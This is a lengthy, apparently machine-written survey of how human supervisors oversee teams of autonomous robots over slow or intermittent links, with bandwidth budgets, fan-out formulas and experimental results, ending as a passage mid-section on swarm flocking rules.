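# Supervising Teams of Autonomous Robots over Limited Communication Links

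## Why attention and bandwidth limit the supervision of robot teams

Teams of autonomous robots now search mines, work under water and carry supplies to front-line soldiers while one or a few people oversee them from a distance. A supervisor, or operator, sets the robots' goals, watches their progress and steps in when needed. Everything the supervisor knows about the robots arrives over a radio or acoustic link, which is often slow, delayed or unavailable in the places where robots are most useful.

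In August 2019 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a robot search contest in a coal mine. *System for multi-robotic exploration of underground environments CTU-CRAS-NORLAB* (Rouček and colleagues, 2021) describes one team's seven robots: one wheeled, two tracked, two six-legged and two quadrotors. The rules let only one person, outside the mine, see the robots' data and send them commands. The team's main radio reached roughly 300 m, and its units were too big for the legged and flying robots. Tunnels, shielded rooms and thick concrete can make a stable link impossible. *NeBula* (Agha, Otsu and colleagues, 2021) describes the team that took second place in the same event. That team planned for its robots to leave the radio network early and do most of the mission alone.

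Supervisory control remains possible in such a place. A person gives goals from time to time, and the machines carry them out on their own. In remote driving, or teleoperation, a person repeatedly watches a camera image, decides and sends back a steering command, so the link delays each correction in both directions. Oberacker, Richter and colleagues (2026), in *MOSAIC*, note that this requires near-continuous contact with little delay. Under supervisory control, the robot makes the fast decisions, such as how to steer around obstacles, with its own sensors and computers, so a slow link delays only the next goal and the report of whether the last one succeeded.

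In the engineer Thomas Sheridan's 1992 definition of supervisory control, the operator gives instructions intermittently but receives information continually. In a mine, the operator does not receive information continually. Rouček and colleagues point out that the problem would disappear with either a perfect link, since the operator's judgment could then replace autonomy, or perfectly autonomous robots, which would need no operator. They add that even those robots would have to send back some of their findings.

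### Two scarce resources

A supervisor can have too little attention for the robots even when the communication link is working. Oberacker and colleagues rehearsed a search for lunar resources in a Swiss quarry, with one operator and a team of five robots, one of which was already out of action with water damage. The robots ran on their own 86% of the time, by a measure that compares autonomous running time with the time the operator spent driving or repairing them. Yet the operator was busy for 78.2% of the mission, spending 31.4% of it driving robots by hand, 27.3% monitoring and about 19.5% troubleshooting.

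Those figures are compatible because small demands add up across a team. On average, each of the four working robots needed manual driving for only 8.45% of the mission, but together they took up about a third of the operator's time. At that rate, driving twelve robots would have taken all of one person's time. The rate comes from a single 40-minute run with unusually many equipment faults, so it may not apply to other teams. But demands add up in other teams too, which limits fan-out, the number of robots one person can supervise at an acceptable level of performance.

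Agha and colleagues found that having to remember tasks also overwhelmed their supervisors and drew their attention away from strategy, until the researchers built a software assistant to take over some of the tasks. The survey *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026) cites work by Wong and Seet in which supervising more robots raised workload and could reduce awareness of the situation, but more automation could make supervisors complacent.

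A link's bandwidth is the amount of data it can carry per second. Reducing the supervisor's workload often takes more bandwidth. A camera image spares the supervisor a good deal of guesswork, but it is among the largest things a robot can send. In the Swiss quarry, the robot that detected rocks automatically suffered water damage. Without it, the operator had to mark targets by hand from maps and camera images, which added to the monitoring and made the video more important.

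Saving bandwidth can demand more of a supervisor's attention. A supervisor who receives only a robot's position and battery level has to work out from memory what the robot was doing and why it has stopped. Some measures save both bandwidth and attention. Rouček and colleagues had each robot send a picture of a suspected object only after enough measurements agreed. This kept images from flooding the network and reduced the false alarms reaching the operator, but the operator never sees the faint sightings that the software discards.

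Researchers have begun to test limits on attention and bandwidth together. The benchmark in *Communication-Aware Heterogeneous Graph Learning for Decentralized Multi-Human Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026) combines human fatigue with a limit on messages, because even a supervisor with time to spare can do little if information arrives too late to reassign a robot.

### Four ways a link can fall short

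Bandwidth is normally low under water. Radio dies out within centimetres in seawater, so vehicles communicate by sound. Durrant, Meyers and colleagues (2025), in *Low-cost Multi-agent Fleet for Acoustic Cooperative Localization Research*, built a small fleet whose acoustic link carries 30 bytes every 4 seconds, or 60 bit/s. A lead vehicle asks the others for their status one at a time, and each answers with 28 bytes giving its position, depth and condition. A human operator can follow this exchange but can send only one command, to abort the mission. *Above and Below* (2026) gives a rate of 62.5 kbit/s for off-the-shelf acoustic modems, about a thousand times as much, but faster links generally have a shorter range. According to *State-of-the-Art Underwater Vehicles and Technologies Enabling Smart Ocean* (2024), hundreds of kilobits per second are possible over tens to a few hundred metres,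 but only tens to hundreds of bits per second over tens of kilometres or more.

Latency is the delay between an event at a robot and the supervisor learning of it, or between sending a command and the robot receiving it. Extra bandwidth can't reduce the part of the delay caused by distance, so latency matters most in space. Mellinkoff and Bailey (2017), in *Quantifying Operational Constraints of Low-Latency Telerobotics for Planetary Surface Operations*, simulated geological exploration with a remotely driven rover. Exploration took 150% longer with a delay of 2.6 seconds, about what a driver on Earth would face with a rover on the far side of the Moon, than with a delay of 0.4 seconds or less.

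Giving the rover a list of instructions in advance avoids steering it through the delay, but the rover must wait whenever the list runs out or no longer fits the situation. Rabideau, Dhamani and colleagues (2025), in *Planning, scheduling, and execution on the Moon*, report that with such lists the Perseverance rover on Mars is idle up to 28% of the time. They also argue that detailed sequences from the ground do not generally scale to teams. In their own mission, NASA's CADRE, three lunar rovers will receive a command such as "explore this region" and divide the work among themselves. CADRE had not flown as of September 2026, according to Kanjumba (2026), in *Exploring the Moon will require rovers that can think for themselves*.

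Underground, the problem is short range, even when a link is fast at close distance. In the coal mine, the Wi-Fi used by Rouček and colleagues carried 50 Mbit/s but faded quickly with distance. Their mid-range radio carried 1 Mbit/s over roughly 300 m. For the greatest reach, they used small relay modules, some of which the larger robots could drop along the way. These carried 432 bit/s, enough for status, position and possible detections.

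Intermittent contact means contact only at certain times or places. Militaries cause it deliberately by jamming radio links. Maksym Skoretskyi, who heads the electronic warfare department of Ukraine's Ground Forces, says in the Censor.NET report *More than 50% of enemy aerial targets are jammed by EW systems* that electronic warfare neutralises more than 50% of enemy aerial targets. His figure comes from one side in the war and covers jammed navigation and video as well as control channels, so it is a rough upper limit on how often a command link fails.

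Ground robots also lose contact with their supervisors. Ukrainian ground robots had carried out more than 100,000 front-line missions by 20 August 2026, and War on the Rocks' *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* lists broken communications among the frequent causes of their loss. When a robot drops out of contact, its supervisor cannot tell whether it is lost or only temporarily disconnected. In March 2026, a drone hit a robot on a 12-hour trip to evacuate a wounded soldier. The robot briefly lost contact, but the soldier survived.

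### A bandwidth budget

Robots send the supervisor status reports on their position, health, progress, findings or need for help. If each report takes 100 bytes and every robot sends one every 5 seconds, each robot needs 160 bit/s. A hundred robots need 16 kbit/s, and a 1 kbit/s link can support six. One video stream at 1 Mbit/s uses as much capacity as the status reports of 6,250 robots.

More generally, if a link carries C bits per second and each robot sends b bytes every T seconds, the number of robots it can serve is

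N = C × T / (8 × b), rounded down.

Applied to the links above, the sum gives very different teams.

| Link | Capacity | Robots reporting 100 bytes every 5 s | Video streams at 1 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wi-Fi underground (Rouček and colleagues) | 50 Mbit/s | 312,500 | 50 |
| Mid-range radio underground (Rouček and colleagues) | 1 Mbit/s | 6,250 | 1 |
| Off-the-shelf acoustic modem, top rate (*Above and Below*) | 62.5 kbit/s | 390 | 0 |
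| Relay modules underground (Rouček and colleagues) | 432 bit/s | 2 | 0 |
| Low-cost acoustic link (Durrant and colleagues) | 60 bit/s | 0 | 0 |

At the top of the table, operators run out of attention long before the link runs out of bandwidth, since nobody can watch fifty video streams. Bandwidth runs out first at the bottom, where the seven robots in the coal mine shared 432 bit/s, enough for each to send a 100-byte report about every 13 seconds.

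Designers can choose the size and timing of reports. If each robot reports once a minute, the 1 kbit/s link can serve 75 robots instead of six, but a robot moving at 1 m/s may be 60 m from its last known position before it reports again. Compression helps somewhat. The shared map data in *Above and Below* averaged between 0.95 and 3.38 kbit/s, well within a fast acoustic modem's capacity. Taking turns also adds delay. The lead vehicle used by Durrant and colleagues waits up to four seconds for each answer, so a round of ten vehicles could take 40 seconds and a round of a hundred nearly seven minutes.

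All these numbers are upper limits, because real links lose messages and resend them. Oberacker and colleagues found that requiring reliable delivery over Wi-Fi added so much latency that it slowed other messages too. They recommend sending most wireless data once and accepting some losses.

A robot that loses contact also builds up a backlog of data to send later. If one of the six robots on the 1 kbit/s link goes out of range for ten minutes and saves its reports, it returns with 96,000 bits to send. Only 40 bit/s of the link is spare, so clearing the backlog takes 40 minutes. *ACHORD* (Saboia et al., 2022) describes a similar problem in the field, where robots built up large queues and then congested the network after contact returned, probably through needless retransmission. A robot can discard an old battery reading, but not a map or a sighting of a survivor. *An Addendum to NeBula*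 (2025) describes how the same group came to rank its data as the team and the distances grew. Some data had to arrive complete but could wait, some had to arrive complete and soon, and some was worth sending only while fresh.

### Limits on behaviour and required reports

A supervisor who cannot watch or steer continuously can still set rules for what robots may do, such as which regions they must avoid or which actions need a person's approval. The supervisor can also require reports within a certain time or from certain places. *MoRoCo* (Tian, Bao and colleagues, 2025) combines both in one system. Operators can mark areas to avoid and set a reporting deadline, T_h, which is the longest a robot's findings may take to reach them. They can also request temporary video or remote driving, and other robots then line up as relays. Robots can ask for confirmation or help. Tian, Bao and colleagues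 warn that without such arrangements, an operator may know nothing of the mission's progress if no robot comes back to report.

A robot can obey a standing limit without communicating. Each CADRE rover, for example, checks its own temperature and power limits and will not start a task that would break them, even if the team's plan is based on outdated information. Stopping several rovers at once does require messages. Rabideau and colleagues reduced the abort message between rovers to a single task number to help it get through a poor link, and they accept that a late message may leave the rovers uncoordinated for a time. A rule that requires human approval also depends on the link, so a robot that is out of contact cannot take any action that needs approval.

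Limits protect only against dangers that somebody foresaw. Reports can reveal unexpected problems that limits miss, but only after they happen, and a robot that has to travel back into range to deliver a report stops exploring while it does so.

Some rules combine the two. In *An Addendum to NeBula*, a robot that has been out of range of the base for more than ten minutes retraces its steps until it regains contact. This is sensible in a mine but can be a weakness under jamming. In The Kyiv Independent's *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*, a Ukrainian officer says his unit switches its jammer on and off so that drones with this kind of rule keep turning back and forth until they run out of fuel.

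### Five approaches and three disputes

Designers have dealt with limited attention and bandwidth in five main ways, and many working systems combine them. A supervisor can attend to one robot at a time, moving to whichever needs help while the others run alone. A supervisor can also give one instruction to the whole group and let the robots settle the details among themselves. Designers can let robots work out of contact and report when they can, as in *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023), where robots drop radio beacons to extend the network and share data to coordinate beyond it. They can instead require robots to stay in contact or report by a deadline, and give up some exploration. Or they can limit what robots may do without permission, whatever the state of the link.

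Their supporters disagree about how much information a supervisor needs, since every extra map or image uses bandwidth and takes time to read. They also disagree about whether human intervention improves results. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) cites search-and-rescue trials by Robinson and colleagues in which operators sometimes helped by redirecting robots to cover more ground, but at other times intervened needlessly or did harm. Finally, they disagree about whether each supervisor should keep a fixed set of robots or a whole fleet should share a pool of supervisors, who help whichever robot needs them but may know little about it at first.

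## Supervising robots one at a time

The most direct way to run a team is to treat each robot as a separate job. The supervisor checks one robot's status, decides what it should do next, sends a goal or a correction and moves on to another robot.

Supervising robots one at a time lets the supervisor understand each robot's situation and correct it. After looking at a robot's map and camera image, the supervisor knows where it is, what it is trying to do and whether it is about to go wrong. In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood had people guide simulated robots through mazes, and the users regularly spotted dead ends and redirected robots before they drove in. Correcting one robot also doesn't disrupt the others, and the team needs no software to divide up tasks or agree on a plan.

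Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, found that one person needs group commands to supervise large numbers of robots, but that using them leaves the person less able to observe and direct any single robot. This matters most when the robots have different jobs, or when one robot's mistake could have serious consequences, such as when it is carrying a wounded soldier.

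Supervising one robot at a time also saves bandwidth, because only that robot has to send images. The bandwidth for images can therefore stay the same whether the team has three robots or thirty, though the traffic from short status reports still grows with the team.

### Fitting interactions into neglect time

Two quantities determine how many robots one supervisor can look after in this way. Neglect time, NT, is the time a robot can be left alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time, IT, is the time the supervisor spends on a robot each time it needs attention. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, obtained fan-out by counting how many other robots a supervisor can deal with before the first one needs attention again. That number is NT/IT. Adding the first robot gives

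fan-out = NT/IT + 1.

Suppose each robot can work alone for 210 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention. While one robot works alone, the supervisor can attend to seven others, so the team can have eight robots. A full round takes 240 seconds and leaves the supervisor no spare time. With a ninth robot, each one would have to work alone for 240 seconds, which is 30 seconds too long.

The formula assumes that the robots are identical and independent, so no robot can do another's job or affect how well that job goes. It also uses average times, and its result depends on what counts as acceptable performance. If the supervisor accepts slower progress, neglect time gets longer and fan-out rises, but each robot does less.

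Crandall and colleagues measured how quickly a neglected robot's performance falls by giving 40 people a second task that kept them away from a simulated robot for a set time. After 30 seconds alone, robots following a list of waypoints were still working at about 40% of capacity. Robots given one instruction for the next junction, or steered with a joystick, had stopped or nearly stopped. They then repeated part of the test with a real robot in a condemned building, where eight people played Tetris between turns. The robot still tolerated neglect better with the waypoint list, but its peak performance was now higher with junction-by-junction instructions. Its estimate of its own position was imprecise, so it did not always go where the person had placed the waypoint.

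Olsen and Wood write the formula differently. They use activity time, AT, which runs from a command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command:

fan-out = AT/IT.

Activity time includes any part of the interaction during which the robot keeps working. If O is the fraction of interaction time that the robot spends working, then AT = O × IT + NT, and fan-out becomes NT/IT + O. A car moves almost the whole time someone is steering it, so O is close to 1. Its neglect time is close to zero, which gives a fan-out of one car per driver. A factory robot does nothing while a technician sets it up, so O is 0, but it may then run for months.

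The two formulas give the same answer when O is 1 but differ by one robot when O is 0, because one counts all the supervisor's robots and the other counts only those working. In the example above, the supervisor has eight robots, but if each stops work during its 30 seconds of attention, only seven are working at any moment.

### What delay does to fan-out

The 30 seconds of interaction time assumed a link with no delay. An interaction might take five exchanges, in which the supervisor asks for an image, sends a goal, checks the robot's proposed route, corrects it and confirms that the robot has set off. If each exchange adds 6 seconds of delay, the interaction takes 60 seconds instead of 30. Fan-out falls to 210/60 + 1 = 4.5, so the supervisor can handle four robots instead of eight, even though the robots' abilities and the supervisor's decisions are unchanged.

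The number of exchanges matters as much as the length of the delay. Throughout the table, neglect time is 210 seconds and the supervisor's own work takes 30 seconds.

| Delay per exchange | Fan-out with five exchanges | Fan-out with one exchange |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 2.6 s | 5.9 | 7.4 |
| 6 s | 4.5 | 6.8 |
| 30 s | 2.2 | 4.5 |

An interface that lets the supervisor send a complete instruction in one message can make up for a lot of delay. But it has to give the supervisor enough information to get the instruction right the first time, and the robot has to handle small obstacles without further instructions. The supervisor could also work with another robot while waiting for a reply, but would then have to remember two half-finished problems and spend time switching between them.

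Low bandwidth lengthens interactions too. A 100-kilobyte picture takes 12.8 seconds to arrive over a 62.5 kbit/s acoustic modem. If the supervisor needed one picture per interaction, fan-out in the example would fall from 8 to 5.9. Over the 432 bit/s relay modules in the coal mine, the same picture would take about 31 minutes, nearly nine times the robot's neglect time. On a link that slow, the supervisor has to work from text and position data or leave the decision to the robot.

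Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), compare communication delay with neglect, because in both cases the robot has to operate without new instructions. They note that engineers working on slow links had already developed ways to lengthen neglect time, such as having the robot follow waypoints and stop safely before obstacles. These methods also reduce the number of exchanges, which is a further benefit on a poor link.

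### What happened in the maze experiments

Olsen and Wood tested their formula with three kinds of simulated robot. The simplest drove towards its goal and stopped at the first obstacle. The second bounced off obstacles, and the most capable planned a path around those it could sense nearby. Users controlled all three the same way, by dragging a marker to where the robot should go. Robots had to touch ten targets in a maze that stayed hidden until they explored it.

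The first volunteers were paid students, and some of them did not try very hard. Olsen and Wood therefore ran races with cash prizes, which produced much higher and more uniform fan-out. Eight people took part in each competition, with 18 robots available to each. The researchers estimated fan-out from the average number of robots moving.

If the formula is right, dividing activity time by fan-out should give the same number for all three robots, because they have the same controls. Olsen and Wood call this number interaction effort, since they could not directly measure the time people spent thinking.

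| Robot | Fan-out, 35% obstacles | Fan-out, 22% obstacles | Interaction effort, 35% obstacles | Interaction effort, 22% obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at obstacles | 1.46 | 1.84 | 3.06 | 2.88 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 2.94 | 3.36 | 2.77 | 3.38 |
| Plans around obstacles | 5.11 | 9.09 | 2.88 | 2.69 |

Fan-out more than tripled between the simplest and the most capable robot, while interaction effort showed no statistically significant difference. This supports the formula only indirectly, because the researchers calculated interaction effort from the formula itself.

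A worse display had the opposite effect. When Olsen and Wood cut the screen resolution so that people had to scroll around the maze, interaction effort rose by 25% to 46%, and fan-out for the planning robots fell from 5.11 to 3.97. The formula also worked less well, because the simplest robots took more effort than the others. With those robots, fan-out was barely above one, and people spent nearly all their time entering commands and did little planning.

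Interaction time also depends on team size. Olsen and Wood divide it into four parts: checking the robots and choosing one, recalling what that robot was doing, working out a solution, and entering the command. The first two should take longer in a bigger team. In another race with the bouncing robots, fan-out fell from 4.44 to 1.62 as the robots' speed increased fivefold. Interaction effort also fell, from 3.51 to 2.53, as one would expect if people had fewer robots to track.

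That race also shows why fan-out should not be treated as a measure of success. The slowest robots gave their supervisors a higher fan-out than the fastest robots did, but covered less ground in total. Multiplying the number of active robots by their speed gives about 13 units of movement for the slowest robots and 24 for the fastest.

A better test is to add robots until the mission stops improving. Olsen and Wood expected performance to rise with each extra robot until the supervisor had no attention left, then level off. They thought it might fall if the surplus robots kept requesting help. They did not measure the plateau, because testing every team size with enough people would have taken too many runs. They also found that crowding can limit performance before the supervisor's attention does. When all the robots started in one corner of the maze, they got in each other's way, so the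 researchers spread them around the edge.

Crandall and Cummings (2007) did look for the plateau in *Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*. Twelve people supervised teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots in eight-minute sessions. The robots had to fetch objects from an unknown maze and get out before time expired. Each time a robot reached an object, the supervisor had to find a named city on a map, which stood in for identifying something in a camera image. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots still inside at the end.

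The amount collected rose with team size up to six robots and then levelled off, while teams of six and eight lost more robots than smaller teams did. Crandall and Cummings estimated fan-out for this task at between four and six robots.

They then checked whether the formulas would have predicted it. One of these, which Cummings and colleagues had proposed earlier, adds the time a robot waits for help, WT:

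fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1.

Waiting time includes the time a robot spends in a queue while the supervisor is busy and the time it spends in trouble before the supervisor notices. If the robots on the delayed link in the earlier example also each waited 10 seconds for attention, fan-out would fall from 4.5 to 4.

The times in the table are the averages that Crandall and Cummings measured, in seconds. The last three columns follow from them by arithmetic.

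| Robots | IT | NT | WT | NT/IT + 1 | NT/(IT + WT) + 1 | Robots not waiting, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.19 | 22.26 | 8.71 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 16.86 | 36.63 | 26.88 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 6 | 15.82 | 44.67 | 45.03 | 3.8 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| 8 | 15.74 | 52.22 | 67.58 | 4.3 | 1.6 | 4.0 |

Neither formula predicts the result well. The version without waiting time gives a different answer for each team size, and its answer falls within the observed range only for the eight-robot sessions. The version with waiting time gives consistent answers across team sizes, but they are far too low. Waiting time results largely from giving one person too many robots, so counting it as part of every interaction lowers the estimate because of the team's size.

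The last column shows why extra robots stopped helping. Going from two robots to four added about one working robot, but going from six to eight added little more than half of one. Each robot in the largest team spent half its time waiting. If each robot received one interaction per cycle, the supervisor was busy about 93% of the time.

### How far the supervisor trusts the robot

Neglect time more than doubled from the smallest teams to the largest, even though the robots' software was the same. In *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, a longer account of the experiment, Crandall and Cummings explain that people with only two robots tended to micromanage them, changing their routes whenever they seemed to behave oddly. People with eight had no time for this and left each robot alone until it reached its goal. People with larger teams also sent robots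 deeper into the maze, which made the journeys longer.

Olsen and Wood had run into the same problem when they first measured neglect time by putting a robot in a random place with a random goal and timing how long it could keep going. These times were much longer than people actually left the robots alone. People stepped in early, or gave the robots short, easy goals because they did not trust them with longer ones.

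Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, therefore split neglect time into how long a robot can manage alone and how long its supervisor thinks it can. The robot's ability sets an upper limit on fan-out. Actual fan-out falls further below that limit as the gap between the robot's ability and the supervisor's estimate widens. As Perkins and colleagues had expected, the two most common older formulas overestimated fan-out in their study. The new model was more accurate.

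In the earlier example, mistakes in either direction can reduce fan-out. The robots can manage alone for 210 seconds, which allows a team of eight. A cautious supervisor who checks each one after 90 seconds has time for only 90/30 + 1 = 4 robots. An overconfident supervisor who leaves each of the eight robots for 300 seconds has plenty of free time, but every robot stands idle for 90 seconds in each 330-second cycle. On average, fewer than six are working, even counting the one receiving attention.

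*Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) compared the same kinds of model as *Fan-Out Revisited* on a different task and also found the new one more accurate. Perkins reports better predictions across three experiments in all, and concludes that making robots more capable does not by itself increase fan-out. The supervisor also has to know what the robots can do. A slow link probably makes this harder, because the supervisor sees less of what a robot does when left alone and so has less reason to trust it.

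These overestimates seem to conflict with Crandall and Cummings's maze experiment, where the formulas mostly gave answers that were too low. This may be partly because they ended neglect time as soon as the person returned to the robot, so every needless check made the robots look less capable. They also based fan-out on the best score, and a team can benefit from a fifth or sixth robot even if that robot spends much of its time waiting.

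Mau (2007) challenged the fan-out formula more strongly in *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University. Mau used mathematics and simulation to argue that the formula gives a lower bound on the largest team a person can manage, not the upper bound people had taken it for. Mau and Dolan (2007) state the same result in *Scheduling for Humans in Multirobot Supervisory Control*.

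The formula can underestimate how many robots one person can supervise when one of them is much weaker than the rest. Under Crandall and colleagues' 2005 test, a supervisor can handle a mixed team if each robot's neglect time is long enough for the supervisor to deal with all the others. Suppose one robot can last only 90 seconds alone, while the others last 210, and every interaction takes 30 seconds. Only three interactions fit into 90 seconds, so the test limits the team to four robots. But the stronger robots do not need a visit in every round. The supervisor can visit three of them, return to the weak one, and then visit three different ones, which makes a team of seven possible.

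Mau calculated how many robots a supervisor could manage if their requests came in a good order, while Perkins and colleagues were interested in how many people actually manage, including the effect of their misjudgments. A good schedule can allow a larger team than the formula does, but a supervisor who misjudges the robots can still manage fewer than the formula allows.

Some of the extra capacity in the Carnegie Mellon work also depends on what is counted. *Scheduling to Minimize Downtime in Human-Multirobot Supervisory Control* (Mau and Dolan, 2006) describes an earlier simulation that counted the robots a supervisor could finish dealing with in 180 units of time. Each interaction took about 5, 25 or 45 units. When the supervisor took robots in order of arrival, the average was 6.6 robots, slightly below the 7.2 that the average interaction time would suggest. Under the paper's own rule,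 which favours short jobs, the number rose to 11.1. But robots with long jobs may still have been waiting at the end, so this does not show that one person could keep eleven robots working indefinitely.

The formula is still useful for comparing designs, for example to estimate the effect of an extra exchange on a slow link. It does not reliably predict how many robots a particular person can supervise, and the human experiments are a better guide to that.

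### When robots depend on one another

All these calculations treat each robot as a separate job. If two robots must meet at a doorway or carry something together, the supervisor also has to think about the pair. *Enabling Human Interaction with Bio-Inspired Robot Teams* uses a classification by Lewis that groups tasks by command complexity, which is how the supervisor's effort grows with the number of robots.

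Some commands take the same effort for any number of robots. For example, a supervisor can tell the entire team to return to base with one order. Swarm control is based on such commands. For other tasks, effort grows in proportion to the size of the team because each robot needs its own goal or help, and fan-out applies to these tasks. Effort grows faster still when the supervisor has to coordinate the robots personally, since each new robot may affect several others. Doubling a team from four robots to eight raises the number of possible pairs from six to 28.

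Even a little coordination can reduce fan-out sharply. In the eight-robot example, each robot takes one-eighth of the supervisor's time. Suppose coordinating each pair of robots takes another 2%, perhaps to keep the two from blocking each other. Five robots would then take 82.5% of the supervisor's time, and six would take 105%. The limit falls from eight robots to five, although neglect time and interaction time haven't changed.

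Dependence between robots can also make the work easier. In another experiment from 2005, Crandall and colleagues asked 24 people to run teams of three simulated robots that had to reach a series of goals. Any robot could take any goal. In the most complicated mazes, people using the simplest controls finished much faster than the researchers had predicted. The prediction assumed that all three robots would need regular attention, but people stationed them in different parts of the maze and ignored each one until a goal appeared nearby.

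Most missions involve more than one kind of work. *Human Teams for Large Scale Multirobot Control* proposes dividing it among a commander who gives single orders to the entire team, operators who handle individual robots, and coordinators who handle robots that depend on each other. If there is only one supervisor, either software has to do the coordinating or the supervisor has to avoid tasks that need it.

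An order to the whole team can go out over the link in one broadcast, while separate instructions need at least one message per robot. A supervisor who coordinates two robots by hand also needs current information from both at the same time, and a delay in either robot's data can make the instruction wrong for the pair.

### Software that directs attention

People are not very good at choosing which robot to help. In Crandall and Cummings's maze sessions, people picked the robot estimated to be the best choice less often as the team grew. They took only about 1.7 seconds to choose, so choosing badly hurt performance more than the time spent choosing.

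Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011), in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*, looked more closely at these choices. In an earlier study with the same kind of task, 16 people did best with four to six robots and worse with eight. They could have avoided the drop by leaving two robots outside the maze, but only three people did. Most sent in too many, then spent the last minute turning back robots that hadn't collected anything yet.

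The researchers built a simulation from the recorded behaviour of these people and their robots, and used it to search for a better order in which to help the robots. For each of the mission's eight minutes, a plan ranked four conditions in which a robot might need help, such as waiting for a goal or being ready to pick up an object. With 24 possible rankings per minute, there were about 110 billion possible plans, so the researchers used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps and alters the best candidates. For most of the first half, the resulting plan put jobs that robots could not do alone ahead of improving their routes. In the last three minutes, it gave low priority to sending robots in. The simulation predicted that this plan would raise the average score with eight robots by nearly three points.

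Twelve new participants then supervised eight robots in three ways. In manual mode, they chose each robot themselves. In guided mode, the screen highlighted the robots that the plan recommended, but they could choose any robot. In automatic mode, they pressed "Next" and the software chose the robot.

The predicted gain did not appear in the experiment, where scores did not differ statistically significantly between the three modes and the average was lowest in automatic mode. With only twelve people, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, but longer interactions also help explain the poor result. Interactions in automatic mode took 1.6 seconds longer than in manual mode, because people sometimes had to work out what was happening to a robot they had not chosen. When the researchers put these longer times into the simulation, its predictions matched the results.

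A computer upgrade also unexpectedly made the simulation's original predictions inaccurate. It had made the mouse wheel more sensitive, which cut the average time for finding a city from 20 seconds to 15. The researchers had to correct for this before they could test the plan. On a real mission, a change in link delay could alter interaction times by much more.

Eight of the twelve participants liked guided mode best, and eight liked automatic mode least, although automatic mode lowered ratings of mental workload. People in guided mode followed the recommendations about 60% of the time. When they could not see the recommendations, their choices matched them about 50% of the time. Several said the highlights had drawn their attention to a robot they would have missed. Crandall and colleagues concluded that software should guide the supervisor's attention without dictating it.

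A simpler kind of help is to put waiting robots in order. Mau and Dolan's 2006 study aimed to reduce downtime, which is the time robots spend waiting for and receiving help. If two robots request help at the same moment, one needing 10 minutes and the other 5, starting with the longer job means the robots are down for 10 and 15 minutes, or 25 in total. Starting with the shorter job reduces the total to 20.

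Requests rarely arrive together, so the researchers also worked out when a supervisor should interrupt one job for another. They assumed that an interrupted job has to restart from the beginning, as taking a soil sample might. Switching then saves time only if the new job is shorter than the current one by more than twice the gap between the two requests. For example, a 7-minute request that arrives two minutes after a 10-minute one should wait, because 7 + 2 × 2 is more than 10, but a 5-minute request should go first.

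In simulation, this rule cut downtime by about 30% compared with serving robots in order of arrival when jobs were of similar length, and by more than 50% in some tests where lengths varied widely. It needs very little bandwidth, since each robot sends only an estimate of how long its job will take, but the estimates must be good. The simulated supervisor also always obeyed the list, while the people in Crandall and colleagues' guided mode did not always do so. The rule treats all jobs as equally important and can leave a long one waiting indefinitely, so a real team would need to give urgent requests priority.

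Order matters even more if the supervisor has to travel from robot to robot. *Traversing Supervisor Problem* (2022) tested software that plans several visits ahead for a supervisor helping robots across a field. In simulation, the robots finished sooner with this software than with the other four methods at every level of robot autonomy. But with small fleets, it sometimes needed more of the supervisor's working time than the alternatives.

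Software can also relieve the supervisor of some tasks. Agha and colleagues built an assistant called Copilot to do this for Team CoSTAR, the group behind NeBula, after a single supervisor became the bottleneck even when the link to the robots was working.

In the fan-out formula, help of this kind shortens interaction time. If an assistant saved 9 of the 30 seconds in the earlier example, the team could grow from eight robots to eleven. On the link with 6 seconds of delay per exchange, the same saving would only raise fan-out from 4.5 to 5.1, because half of each interaction is spent waiting for messages. An assistant on a slow link has to reduce the number of exchanges as well as the supervisor's work.

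## Commanding the group as a whole

A supervisor can avoid repeating those exchanges for every robot by giving the whole team one instruction and letting the robots divide the work. On the delayed link in the earlier example, each interaction took 60 seconds, so handling twenty robots one at a time would take 20 minutes. One order to the group would take about 60 seconds, even for two hundred robots.

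The main argument for directing robots as a swarm, a large group whose members coordinate among themselves, is that neither the supervisor's effort nor the command traffic has to grow with the team. A 100-byte order takes about 13 seconds to send over the 60 bit/s acoustic link described earlier. Separate orders to a hundred robots would take 22 minutes, and the first might be out of date before the last was sent. A single broadcast to all hundred takes 13 seconds. The order also doesn't depend on any particular robot, so the others can carry on when one fails.

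*Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022) describes a system of this kind. The user draws on a touchscreen where the rovers should gather, and software turns the drawing into a target distribution, a map of how densely the rovers should cover each area. Every rover receives the same map. The user watches the swarm spread out to match it and then makes the next drawing.

Commanding the group as a whole reduces only command traffic. Report traffic still grows with the size of the team, unless the robots first combine their reports into a summary such as the group's centre, spread and number of robots. The robots also have to sense or communicate with their neighbours to coordinate, so a swarm partly replaces long-range messages with short-range ones.

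### How one order moves many robots

Many swarms use flocking rules that Craig Reynolds published in 1987. Each robot reacts only to nearby robots. It moves away from any that are too close (separation), matches their average velocity (alignment) and moves towards their average position (cohesion). In the version that Yadav, Jörg and Jain (2026), in *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper*, used for a simulated flock, each member updates its velocity at every step:

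new velocity = old velocity + w_s × S + w_a × A + w_c × C.

S, A and C are the corrections for separation, alignment and cohesion, and the weights set how strongly each one counts. A high cohesion weight produces a tight group like a school of fish, while a low one produces a looser group that splits more easily.

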